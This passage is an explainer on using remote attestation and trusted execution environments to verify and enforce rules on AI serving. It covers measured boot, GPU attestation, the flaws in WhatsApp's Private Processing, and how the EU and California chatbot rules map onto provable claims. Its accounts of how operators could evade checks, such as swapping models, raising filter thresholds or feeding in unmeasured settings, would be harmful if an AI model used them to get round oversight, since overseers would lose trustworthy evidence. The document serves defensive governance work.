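# Remote attestation as a way to enforce rules on AI use, and where it stops at the user interface

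## What remote attestation is and what it could do for rules on AI

In remote attestation, a machine sends signed evidence of its hardware and software state to a distant party, who checks it. A company can use it to keep compromised laptops off its network, and a bank can use it to refuse business with a tampered system. It could also help people enforce rules on how others run AI. For example, a regulator could check that hospitals run only audited models, or a developer could check that licensees run a required safety filter in front of its model. Most people reach large AI models over the internet, so the machines these rules concern are usually in somebody else's data centre.

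A customer who pays for a named hosted model sees only the answers, which the company running the machines (the operator) could have produced with a cheaper substitute. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested how well a customer could detect the swap. They trained classifiers to tell the output of four open models from that of quantized copies, which store the model's numbers at lower precision and cost less to run. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. Asking the model to identify itself hardly helped. Its answers sometimes gave the right family and developer, but they gave the right size or precision less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction could usually make it identify itself as another company's model. A dishonest operator can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

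Later work has partly closed this gap. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an auditor plants a secret statistical mark, different for each model, in the short reasoning summaries that some services show beside an answer. The mark reliably exposed swaps to another model family or size. But the test covers only the summary, so an operator who generates the answer separately could take it from any source. Zhang and colleagues point to attestation of the serving machines for proof about the answer itself, which gives stronger evidence but needs the operator's cooperation.

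A host's written promise doesn't help customers, because they can't see whether its machines follow it. In November 2026 OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes prompts on to many companies hosting models, dropped three of those companies after the security firm Dragos planted some two million fake secrets in prompts as bait, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the marketplace also withdrew "zero data retention" status from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which hosts serve models, some only as a precaution. These incidents involved data handling rather than the identity of models, but customers had still been relying on a stated policy they couldn't check.

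The word "attestation" has a looser meaning in AI governance. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies it to technical assurances about a model's performance or fairness, and to documents that companies use for internal reviews and regulatory reporting. Such a document is a written promise, whereas remote attestation starts from evidence signed by hardware.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

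A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Anyone who runs the function on the same file gets the same hash, changing one byte gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. When hardware records the hash of software or data as it loads, engineers call that hash a measurement.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that private key for exactly that message.

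The checker also needs to know whose key signed the report. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular owner or device. Certificates can form a chain, in which the key certified by one certificate signs the next, so a checker needs to hold only the top key in advance. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the chain for AMD's server processors. AMD's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, one per processor family. The intermediate key signs a certificate for a key unique to one chip and one version of its firmware (the low-level software built into the machine), and the chip signs its reports with that key.

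### One attestation, step by step

The usual names for the parties come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published in 2023 as RFC 9334. The attester is the machine that produces evidence, the verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. The verifier relies on an endorser, typically the manufacturer, to vouch for the hardware, and on a reference value provider to state which measurements approved software should produce.

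Suppose a regulator requires hospitals to use only chat services that run an approved filter. The operator's server is the attester, the regulator's checking service is the verifier, and the hospital is the relying party. AMD endorses the chip, and the auditor who examined the filter supplies the reference values.

The server starts from code fixed in read-only memory. That code hashes the next program, records the result and only then starts the program, which does the same for the one after it, up through the operating system's kernel to the chat service. Storing every hash separately would take a lot of protected memory, so the hardware keeps one running value and folds each new measurement into it:

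$$M_{\text{new}} = H(M_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $m$ is the measurement of whatever is about to load, and the bars mean that the two strings are joined end to end. The final value depends on every item and on the order in which the items loaded. A rogue program cannot hide that it loaded, because its hash went into the running value before it started, and it can only add to that value, not restore an earlier one. To get back to the approved result, it would have to find an input that makes the hash equal a chosen value, which is computationally infeasible.

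AMD's version, as Asad and colleagues describe it, hashes more information at each step. A security processor on the chip, separate from the cores that run customers' programs, measures the initial memory page by page. For each page, it hashes together the current running value, the hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and permissions. Identical code at a different address therefore gives a different final value.

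An operator could still run the approved software once, save the report and reuse it indefinitely. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and accepts only a report that contains it. A signed timestamp would also work, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many protected environments have no trustworthy internal clock.

The chip then signs the attestation report, which on AMD's processors is about a kilobyte long. The report contains the final measurement, the firmware versions, settings such as whether debugging is on, and 64 bytes that the software can set to any value, which hold the nonce.

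The verifier follows the certificates up to its own stored copy of AMD's root key, checks the list of revoked certificates and verifies the report's signature. These steps show only that a genuine AMD chip produced the report. The verifier must also compare the measurement with the reference value, confirm that the nonce is the one it sent, and reject machines that have debugging on or firmware with known vulnerabilities. The relying party, in this case the hospital, then decides whether to send its patients' questions.

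The result can reach the relying party in different ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester collects a signed result from the verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the relying party forwards the raw evidence to the verifier each time. The passport model seems more practical for a service with millions of customers, though each customer sees a slightly older result.

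The rule is written into the appraisal policy, the architecture's term for the conditions that evidence must meet. Whoever writes that policy and supplies the reference values decides what counts as compliance. If the operator does both, it is certifying itself, no matter how good the cryptography is.

### One program or a whole virtual machine

Measured start-up records what software loaded, but it does not stop an operator with full control of the machine from reading or altering that software's memory afterwards. Preventing this requires running the software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor designed to keep the operator from reading or changing its contents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists the properties that matter for AI: even the operating system's kernel cannot access the TEE's memory, debugging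 tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed proof of the code it runs.

TEEs differ in how much they enclose. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single application. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that early environments of this kind had little memory and needed specially written software. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) support confidential virtual machines, which protect a whole virtual computer, including its operating system. The hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones, can normally read all of their memory. SEV-SNP encrypts that memory with keys the hypervisor does not have.

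Confidential virtual machines suit AI better because existing software runs in them with little change. However, there is more code to examine, because the measurement covers a kernel and everything packed in with it rather than one small program. A flaw in the kernel could let an attacker replace the filter after start-up. Large models also need graphics processors, which have to be attested separately.

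### What a valid report proves

If every check passes and nobody has stolen or misused the signing keys, attestation shows the verifier that particular software was loaded on genuine hardware with particular firmware. This is much more than a customer can learn from a text box, but still quite narrow.

Remote attestation does not show that the software behaves well. Asad and colleagues say that a measurement identifies software but does not establish how it behaves, so if the approved image contains a back door, the chip will measure the back door correctly and the report will pass. The launch measurement also does not reveal an attacker who broke in afterwards. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes the same distinction for a public agency that scores research proposals with a language model. Attestation can show an applicant that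 the declared model and scoring rubric processed the proposal, without exposing either, but it does not show whether the score was fair.

Unaltered software can also send data elsewhere. In an example from Gloria Z, a user runs an AI assistant inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud and confirms that it is exactly the intended program. That program forwards every prompt to Anthropic's model on a server outside the TEE. The attestation is valid, but Anthropic can see the prompts.

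A report also covers only the environment that produced it. The operator can start a second virtual machine on the same chip, with another model and no filter, and the first machine's report will look the same. The measurement does not identify the person typing the prompts.

### Evidence and enforcement

Within these limits, attestation could support several kinds of rules. Gloria Z describes serving software that passes every prompt through a safety classifier, admits only users with a signed authorisation or a proof of age that does not reveal who they are, and writes a tamper-evident log of usage. If attestation shows that this software is loaded, an auditor can confirm the safeguards are in place without reading anyone's conversations. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside TEEs so that users can later verify that the model they are using is compliant.

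Attestation provides evidence, but an operator who fails a check can keep serving the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the tools for governing AI in use into monitoring, which observes; verification, which attests; and enforcement, which constrains. An earlier companion work, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), makes the same division for hardware and also counts penalties as enforcement. A failed check could therefore lead to a fine. It could also lead to the machine being immediately denied something it needs, if someone has made access to that thing conditional on passing.

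Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that ships a machine-learning model encrypted and releases the key only to a device that passes attestation. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, cloud key services can work the same way, decrypting data only when the request comes from inside an attested TEE. A machine that sends no report gets no key, just as if it had failed attestation. If a rule uses attestation only to collect evidence, somebody has to notice the missing report and act on it.

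AMD's chips can block software even earlier, at launch. The owner of a virtual machine may sign an "identity block" stating the measurement it expects, and the launch fails if the software does not match. Without the block, a verifier learns of the mismatch only from the report, after the wrong software has run. But the block is optional, and the owner hands it to the same hypervisor it is meant to constrain. A dishonest operator could presumably leave it out, so someone still has to check later reports for the owner's key and, if it is missing, withhold something the operator needs. Refusals of any kind constrain only an operator who lacks something. An operator who already has an unencrypted copy of the model can ignore the check, and the rule-maker must then rely on inspections and fines.

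Limited availability is another obstacle. Ansari found that, as of September 2026, none of four large vendors (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) offered TEE-attested inference through their developer APIs, although Amazon and Google sell TEEs as cloud infrastructure. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology, and estimates that the mechanism is two to three years from use. Some consumer products already run AI in confidential virtual machines, according to Gloria Z, who describes designs from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil.

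### From the chip to the person

Rules on AI use are mostly about what happens to people, and the chip is connected to a person through firmware, software, the model, the network, the client and the screen. The manufacturer's certificates cover the chip. The attestation report lists the firmware versions and contains the measurement of the software. That measurement doesn't cover model weights loaded after start-up, so the measured software has to hash them. For the network, the server can create an encryption key inside the TEE and put the key's hash into the report's 64 free bytes, which shows that an encrypted connection ends inside the attested machine and not at an impostor in between.

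The server's evidence doesn't cover what happens after the server sends an answer. The client, meaning the app or web page on the user's side, decrypts the answer and can display it, change it or drop part of it. It may never have checked the attestation report. The answer often passes through other companies' servers on the way as well. Attestation can help enforce a rule that every answer must pass a filter, because the filter is part of the software being measured. If the rule is that users must see a notice that they are talking to a machine, attestation can show at most that the server sent the notice.

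Attestation can also start from the user's own device. FIDO, a login standard that Birkholz and colleagues include among their use cases, has the device itself check a fingerprint or PIN and uses attestation to show the website that the device is trustworthy. This shows that a genuine device accepted a fingerprint or PIN, but not whose fingerprint the owner enrolled or who picked up the device afterwards.

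## Turning a usage rule into a claim a machine can prove

A verifier compares a measurement with a reference value. A law or a contract contains neither, so someone first has to restate the rule as a property of software, find a build that has this property, and publish the build's measurement as the reference value. Attestation then shows that a machine loaded that build. Confidence that the build has the property depends on how well someone reviewed the code.

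### An example rule

Suppose a regulator decides that every public chatbot must:

- (a) run a registered model;
- (b) pass every message through an approved filter;
- (c) keep a tamper-evident count of uses;
- (d) tell users that they are talking to an AI;
- (e) turn away anyone under 18.

The model, filter and count requirements apply to software on the operator's server. To check the model, the measured software can hash the weights as it loads them, and the verifier can look up that hash in the register. To check the filter, an auditor reads the serving code and confirms that every message to the model and every answer from it must pass through the filter. To check the count, the auditor confirms that the code logs every use and that nobody can change an old entry without leaving a trace. Once the auditor has approved the code, a valid attestation report is good evidence that the server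 meets all three requirements.

The notice requirement is about what appears on a screen, which the client controls.

The age requirement is about a person. The server can refuse every session without a valid proof of age, and attestation can show that the server runs software that does this. But the proof has to come from someone who knows the user's age, and an adult can still hand a logged-in phone to a child.

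It seems better to keep the original wording of the last two requirements and treat the server's report as one piece of evidence. If the regulator narrowed the requirements to what a server can prove, which is that it sends a notice and requires proof of age, an operator could comply fully while children used a chatbot with no visible notice.

### The same sorting for real rules

Real rules mix the same three subjects. The laws in the table include Article 50 of the EU's AI Act (current text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page) and California's SB 243 (*Companion chatbots*, 2025). The last row covers limits that AI developers set for their own services.

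| Rule | Server | Screen | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Machine-readable marks in AI-generated content | Notice that the user is dealing with an AI; labels on deepfakes | Whether the AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person |
| California, SB 243 | Safeguards against self-harm content; count of crisis referrals | AI notice; break reminders; warning about suitability for minors | Whether the operator knows that the user is a minor |
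| Developers' own limits | Where the model runs | | The user's country and age |

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU adopted in June, granted one extension. The extension, which has now expired, gave generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output.

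The marking duty is the easiest part of Article 50 to prove at the server, because an auditor can confirm that the serving code marks everything it produces. But the marks must also be effective and robust, as far as is technically feasible, and only testing can show whether they are.

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI is harder to turn into a claim a machine can prove, because it governs the design of software but people are informed on a screen. Providers must design their systems so that people are informed clearly and no later than the first interaction. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) let providers choose any appropriate technique that meets these conditions and takes account of children and people with disabilities. They place the duty on the company that offers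 the chatbot under its own name. A developer that only supplies the model to such a company is outside Article 50. The company offering the chatbot will often control the app as well as the server, so it can fix the part that the server's attestation doesn't cover.

Article 50 does not require or mention attestation. A provider could show attestation reports to an authority, but the article does not require the authority to accept them.

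California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It has requirements similar to four parts of the example rule. Operators may let a chatbot engage with users only if they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which resembles the filter requirement. From July 2027 they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, without including any personal information. An attested counter would suit this report well because it could give the state reason to believe the number without anyone reading a conversation.

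SB 243 also requires an AI notice wherever a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. The law does not mention attestation. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The word "knows" weakens the protection for minors, because an operator that never asks about age will rarely know that a user is a minor. California has since changed this with SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026 and which replaces SB 243's provisions on minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties start that July, so the older provisions still apply in December 2026.

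Under Adam's Law, operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. In an app, they will mostly rely on an age bracket that the phone's operating system or app store passes on. For web browsers, the state's proposed regulations would accept facial age estimation, government identification or a cryptographic proof of age, but not a user's own statement of their age.

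If an operator chooses to give all its users the children's settings, such as having the chatbot's long-term memory off by default, compliance with those settings depends on the server software rather than on who is typing, so attestation can help prove it. Adam's Law also requires independent audits, and an auditor could presumably use attestation reports as part of the evidence.

Developers' own limits are similarly split between where the user is and where the model runs. According to Ansari, OpenAI makes free access conditional on a list of supported countries, and Anthropic lets API customers choose whether their requests are processed in the United States or globally. Even the model's location is hard to prove, because a standard attestation report doesn't include it. Ansari points out that providers' regional records don't prove it either, since they show where a request entered the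 system and where the provider routed it, not which hardware ran it. For age limits, Anthropic's privacy policy provides for collecting identity documents, biometric data and age checks in certain circumstances. All these controls rely on account settings, documents and the providers' own statements, not on attestation.

### Accuracy, policy-adherence and completeness

To show compliance, an operator has to declare what its machines did, and an inspector has to decide whether to believe the declaration. Gloria Z borrows this arrangement from nuclear inspections in a June 2026 essay that came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. States declare their nuclear facilities and materials, and an AI company would declare its workloads. It might declare, for example, that a server ran a particular model on a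 particular input at a particular time and produced a particular output, with hashes in place of the text so that inspectors don't need to see it.

Gloria Z proposes three tests for such declarations. Suppose a chatbot operator declares that it hosted 10,000 conversations yesterday, all with a registered model behind the approved filter.

- *Accuracy* asks whether the declaration is true of those 10,000 conversations. The operator might have named the registered model while running a cheaper one.
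- *Policy-adherence* asks whether the declared activity satisfies the rule. An honest operator could be running a filter that skips very long messages.
- *Completeness* asks how much activity the operator left out, whether on machines that nobody knows about or on a hidden share of known ones.

Attestation helps most with accuracy, because the chip's signed measurement replaces the operator's word about which program was loaded. It helps with policy adherence only if someone has reviewed the code and can confirm that the reviewed source produced the program the chip measured. It does little for completeness, and Gloria Z sees no settled design for achieving that.

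Completeness matters more to a regulator counting every use than to a user checking one server. A user who checks the server before a conversation learns what it is running, regardless of what the operator does elsewhere. But the regulator needs a log that covers every machine. If the operator sends half its conversations to an undeclared machine, the log will omit them, even though nobody has tampered with it.

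### Checking the software instead of reading the chats

To enforce the filter requirement, a regulator could read a sample of users' conversations or check how the attested software handles data. Gloria Z argues that the second option avoids a loss of personal privacy, which would be among the worst possible failures of AI governance. When the filter flags a message, a separate private AI system can decide what to do, under privacy rules that auditors check in the same way. The method could also show that a government isn't using an AI service for surveillance.

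Ansari gives a legal reason to look for an alternative to monitoring individual queries. Such monitoring is legally closer to intercepting communications than to financial reporting, and it is unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR would allow it in the detail enforcement needs. Attestation could in principle keep queries private, but Ansari finds that no regulatory framework yet exists for requiring this kind of attestation.

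The privacy argument is convincing about whether a safeguard is in place, but less convincing about whether it works. A filter that did well in testing may miss a new way of asking for dangerous information, and the evidence would be in conversations that nobody reads. The regulator would have to rely on users' complaints, tests by outside researchers, or statistics that the attested software publishes.

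Privacy also depends on the approved software, which could be written to keep all of a user's data. The timing and volume of traffic can identify people even when its content is encrypted, so a usage log with exact times might reveal some of what the encryption protects. Companies will want to keep parts of their serving software secret, and Gloria Z leaves open whether an auditor who sees only some of it can judge all of it.

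### What is available, and against whom it works

Companies already sell filters, usage records and access controls. To find out how far a regulator could rely on them, Ansari classified twenty mechanisms for governing AI in use: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. The ratings draw on academic work and on documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as it stood in May 2026. They use a four-step scale:

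- *currently deployable*: a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially;
- *near-term*: the technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling up;
- *requires R&D*: key components are missing, and the work would take five to ten years;
- *speculative*: nobody has implemented the idea in production.

Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious rating.

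Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms were rated currently deployable, two near-term, two as requiring R&D and one speculative. The fifteen include output filters and per-query usage records, so the technology for the filter and count requirements largely exists. But a mechanism can be deployable without being trustworthy. All four companies report how much text each request used, for example, but a regulator has to trust the company's own figures. Three of the five mechanisms that aren't ready would supply the missing proof: attestation of the serving machines, mathematical proofs that a given model produced a given answer, and hardware-backed certificates for individual answers.

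Ansari then distinguished four roles whose holders might try to bypass each mechanism. The developer trains the model, the deployer serves it, the user sends it prompts, and the fine-tuner retrains it or builds other software around it. Each role has three levels of capability, the highest being that of a state. In the example rule, the main suspect is the operator, whom Ansari calls the deployer.

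The mechanisms do best against users with few resources, where Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty adequate. Against deployers, the number falls from nine at the lowest level to two at the middle level and none at the state level. A deployer that hosts the model itself can switch off the filter or the usage counter. Attestation and the cryptographic signing of a model's calls to outside tools remain adequate at the middle level because both depend on signatures that the deployer can't easily forge. A state might compromise the signing keys, so Ansari rates both as only partial at the state level. Rate limits are also partial at that level, and the other seventeen mechanisms are inadequate.

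Attestation also works well against a mid-level attacker who fine-tunes the model, because retraining changes the weights and therefore their hash. A filter can fail against the same attacker if the retrained model has learned not to trigger it.

These ratings warrant caution, partly because those for attestation assume that providers will build it into their products. Ansari also rates attestation adequate against a mid-level deployer but not against the weakest one, which is odd because a weaker opponent should be easier to stop.

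A second rater scored the readiness of seven mechanisms chosen at random from the twenty, agreeing exactly on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.74 when larger disagreements counted for more and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Ansari acknowledges that seven is a small sample, and the check did not cover the 240 ratings against adversaries. The broad decline in ratings as deployers become more capable is therefore more believable than any single rating.

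### Choices to write into the rule

The rule-maker has to record who verifies the reports, such as the regulator, an independent auditor or the user's own app. Gloria Z points out that an auditor's check closely resembles the one that apps for private AI services already run at the start of a session, so a regulator needn't do all the checking itself. The rule should also name who supplies the reference values and how quickly they must do so. If a filter's maker releases an urgent fix on Friday and the approved list isn't updated until Monday, an honest operator must either install the fix and fail the check all weekend or keep running the faulty filter.

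The claim also has to record who is distrusted. Commercial TEEs are designed to guard against a dishonest operator who wants to cut corners. In an international treaty, as Gloria Z notes, the opponent may be a state that has physical access to the chips and influence over their manufacturer. An attestation report that is good enough against the operator may be worthless against the state. For a national rule on chatbots, it would be reasonable to distrust the operator and its staff while trusting the chip's manufacturer and the filter's auditor.

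Finally, the rule has to state what happens when a server fails a check. Running an unregistered model is more serious than missing last week's firmware update. Gloria Z would treat machines on old firmware as insecure as soon as a patch for a known flaw appears. That is the safest policy, but it could cut off thousands of users because an operator was slow to update. Leaving the response vague is also risky, because Gloria Z expects attackers to easily exploit people who neglect updates and ignore revoked keys out of complacency. The regulator might therefore give an operator seven days to update its firmware, but withhold the model's decryption key at once if the report is missing or shows an unregistered model.

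## Recording the software, the model and the accelerator in the measurement

Requirements (a) to (c) of the example rule are that a chatbot must run a registered model, pass every message through an approved filter and keep a tamper-evident count of uses. An operator can prove all three with a confidential virtual machine, as long as the evidence covers everything that could change the outcome:

1. The operator builds a software image, a file containing the kernel, the serving program, the filter, the counter and their settings.
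2. An auditor reviews the source code, confirms that the image came from it and publishes the image's measurement as a reference value.
3. At launch, the processor measures the image. A program in the image then hashes the model weights, compares the result with the registered hash, and asks the graphics processors for their own attestation.
4. If any check fails, the machine refuses to serve. Otherwise it adds the results to its attestation report.
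5. The verifier compares the launch measurement and the added results with the reference values.

### What to measure

Gloria Z argues that the evidence must cover every component that influences how the model answers. For a chatbot, these are:

- *Firmware and bootloader.* They load the kernel and check it. A bootloader that checks carelessly could start a different kernel while the report still showed the approved one.
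- *Kernel and its start-up options.* The kernel controls every other program, so an altered one could switch off the filter or rewrite the count.
- *Serving program.* It decides whether a message reaches the filter at all.
- *Filter.* This is often a model too, with its own weights and a score above which it blocks a message. An operator who can raise that score can keep the filter running while it blocks nothing.
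- *Configuration.* A single setting may turn off logging or send some users to another model.
- *System prompt*, the operator's standing instructions to the model. A registered model can behave very differently under instructions that the auditor never tested.
- *Model weights and tokenizer* (the tokenizer turns text into the numbers that the model reads). Without their hashes, the operator could run any model behind the approved filter.

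The count also has to survive a restart. A confidential virtual machine loses its memory when it stops, and the operator, who controls the disk, could restore an older copy of the log. To prevent this, the measured program can include the previous entry's hash in each new entry and regularly send the latest hash to a log that the operator doesn't control.

### Settings that WhatsApp's measurement missed

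WhatsApp's Private Processing uses a language model to summarise users' messages inside TEEs, so that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, can't read them. Six consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits examined it in February 2025, before launch, with full access to the source code and machines. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity. The system was meant to protect privacy rather than enforce a usage rule, but it depended on the measurement in the same way.

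Two of the serious flaws came from inputs that nobody had measured. The virtual machine read some settings files from a disk supplied by the host, and a malicious Meta engineer could have used one of them to make the machine run extra code. The host also supplied tables describing the machine's hardware, and someone controlling the host could have added fake devices to the tables and used those devices to reach protected memory. In both cases, the attestation report would still have passed.

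Meta fixed the two flaws differently. It left the settings outside the measurement, but the machine now accepts only a fixed list of them, with short values made of harmless characters. For the hardware tables, it put the expected hash into the launch measurement and made the bootloader check the tables against it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) accepts either approach, as long as developers measure data or treat it as potentially hostile. Measuring is safer for a usage rule, because a filter's blocking score is a short, harmless-looking number, and changing it could defeat the rule without any malicious code.

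The machine compared its model weights and prompts with a public log, but another flaw let the main service start even when they didn't match, and users couldn't tell. The service now starts only if they match.

Two more of the serious flaws were in how WhatsApp's app checked attestation reports. The app didn't require a fresh value in each report, so an attacker who had broken into a machine once could have reused its report indefinitely. It also took the firmware version from the report instead of from AMD's certificate, which would have let compromised old firmware pass as new.

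Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly. The other eight were low-severity or informational. Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to implementation rather than to TEEs themselves, but expects other deployments to have the same flaws.

### Hashing the weights

A large model's weights usually come in several files. A program can hash each file and then hash the list of results, but the list has to include the file names. Meta's scheme took the files in alphabetical order and combined the hashes of their contents, leaving out the names. Hess and colleagues give the example of two prompt files, one for long conversations and one for short ones. Someone could rename the files so that the system used the short-conversation prompt for long conversations, and the combined hash would stay the same. Someone could also rename a file that reviewers had ignored so that the system loaded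 it as the model.

Hess and colleagues recommended packing the files into one archive that preserves their names, and hashing the archive. Meta hasn't done this. It replied that these files can't run code and that its internal controls make the attack less feasible. That answer is reasonable if the only worry is stolen messages, but a regulator who needs to know which model is running should insist on the fix.

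The operator controls the disk, so if a program hashes a file there and reads it again later to load the model, the operator can swap the file in between. The program should first copy the weights into protected memory, then hash that copy and use it to answer questions. Gloria Z also warns against hashing too early during loading. If a program hashes the full model and then quantizes it, the report shows the original model while the program runs a lower-precision version. The auditor can either approve the conversion code as part of the image or require a hash of the converted weights.

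Some weight files can contain program code as well as numbers. Meta's servers originally loaded such files, so a file loaded as a model could have changed the software around it. Meta has since moved to serving software that doesn't accept them.

### Extending the measurement beyond start-up

The launch measurement doesn't detect later break-ins, and, as Gloria Z points out, it doesn't show whether a program ever runs. In a design by the start-up Tinfoil, the launch measurement therefore covers a configuration file and a small boot program. The boot program runs first, enforces the configuration, collects attestations from the graphics processors and adds the results to the report that the hardware signs.

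Operators often want to load programs after start-up so that they can update one without rebuilding the whole image. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module to the measured kernel. The module hashes the running AI program, signs the hash and sends it to a checking service, which releases decryption keys only if the program is approved.

*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) instead uses a signed list of approved containers, which are packages holding a program and the libraries it needs. Measured code on the machine rejects any container that isn't on the list. But whoever holds the list's signing key could presumably approve new software without changing the launch measurement, so a regulator would have to hold that key or review every version of the list.

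Measurements added later are also easier to fake. Hess and colleagues reviewed a proposal by Meta to use containers and noted that an attacker who broke out of a container and took over the virtual machine could issue reports with false container measurements. They recommended checking each container against a public log before loading it, so that a malicious one would at least leave a trace.

The image should also give people few ways to change it while it runs. Schambach and colleagues warn that administrators of Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, can open a command session inside a confidential virtual machine. The launch measurement will stay the same whatever they type. Gloria Z recommends images without a command shell, remote login or package installer.

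### Attesting the graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of a large model's arithmetic. They have their own memory and firmware, which the main processor's launch measurement doesn't cover. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs offer a confidential mode that blocks the host from accessing the GPU's protected memory and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the main processor.

The GPU attests separately, to software inside the confidential virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describe the steps:

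1. The software sends the GPU a nonce.
2. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and its measurements, signed with an attestation key. It derives this key from a secret in the chip and from measurements of its firmware.
3. The software follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate and asks an NVIDIA online service whether any of them has been revoked.
4. The software downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the driver and firmware versions named in the report, and compares them with the GPU's measurements.
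5. If everything matches, the software can switch the GPU to a "ready" state.

The operator could combine the processor's report from one machine with a GPU report from another, so a distant verifier needs more than two valid reports. The virtual machine and the GPU therefore agree on a secret session key and encrypt their traffic with it, which ties the virtual machine to the GPU it checked. The virtual machine then includes the GPU's evidence in the report that the main processor signs. The verifier trusts the GPU result because the launch measurement identifies the software that checked the GPU.

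WhatsApp's system initially switched on the GPUs' confidential mode but never verified their attestation reports, so an insider could have installed a device that posed as a protected GPU and recorded users' data. The machine now checks its GPUs, and the switches that connect them, before the main service starts. When Hess and colleagues reviewed the fix, the image contained fixed reference values, and Meta planned to add revocation checks later.

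The largest models need several GPUs, and the links between them also carry the model's data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts those links as well as the connection to the main processor. The GPUs release their session keys only after the attestation chain has passed. Since each GPU has its own identity, the measured software should refuse to start unless it has a report from every one.

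If several machines share the work, each needs its own processor report, and every report must be checked. WhatsApp uses three kinds of confidential virtual machine: one receives requests, one runs the model and one checks the model's output. The user's phone verifies the first, which verifies the other two. Hess and colleagues found that an attacker could make the first machine send a request to a genuine machine of the wrong kind. In a chatbot with a separate filter machine, this could let answers skip the filter even though every report was valid. Meta now limits connections to a set of trusted types, but Hess and colleagues recommend naming the exact type required for each request.

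Schambach and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion parameters on one H200 GPU in confidential mode and measured a throughput overhead of 62.8% compared with an ordinary machine. The overhead fell to 35.0% as they processed more requests together. Their system for measuring the AI program added no detectable further overhead.

### Proving how a model was trained and tested

A weight hash identifies a model but doesn't show how it was trained or tested. A regulator may have registered the model because of a safety score that the developer obtained from a different model. Property attestation addresses this by running the test inside a TEE and signing hashes of its inputs and outputs.

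Duddu and colleagues published Laminator, an early system of this kind, in 2025. Asokan explains in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* that it used Intel SGX to attest the distribution of an attribute in a dataset, as well as a model's training, evaluation and individual answers. The overhead was at most 2.05% for dataset attributes, 0.32% for training and 0.35% for evaluation. Laminator handled only small models because SGX couldn't use a GPU.

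*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to large language models, using an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100. For an evaluation, PAL\*M hashes the model, the tokenizer, the test questions and the score. It puts these hashes into the processor's report, along with the GPU's attestation and a challenge that shows the report is fresh. The verifier can then confirm that this model got this score on this test, without seeing the weights.

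PAL\*M also covers data preparation, fine-tuning, quantization, single answers and whole chats. The proofs can form a chain. If the output hash in the fine-tuning proof matches the input hash in the evaluation proof, the developer tested the model that came out of fine-tuning.

Large datasets pose a problem because they often stay on the disk, where the operator can alter them during training. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it. But training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time. PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which multiplies the records' hashes together:

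$$\mathrm{MSH}(D) = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

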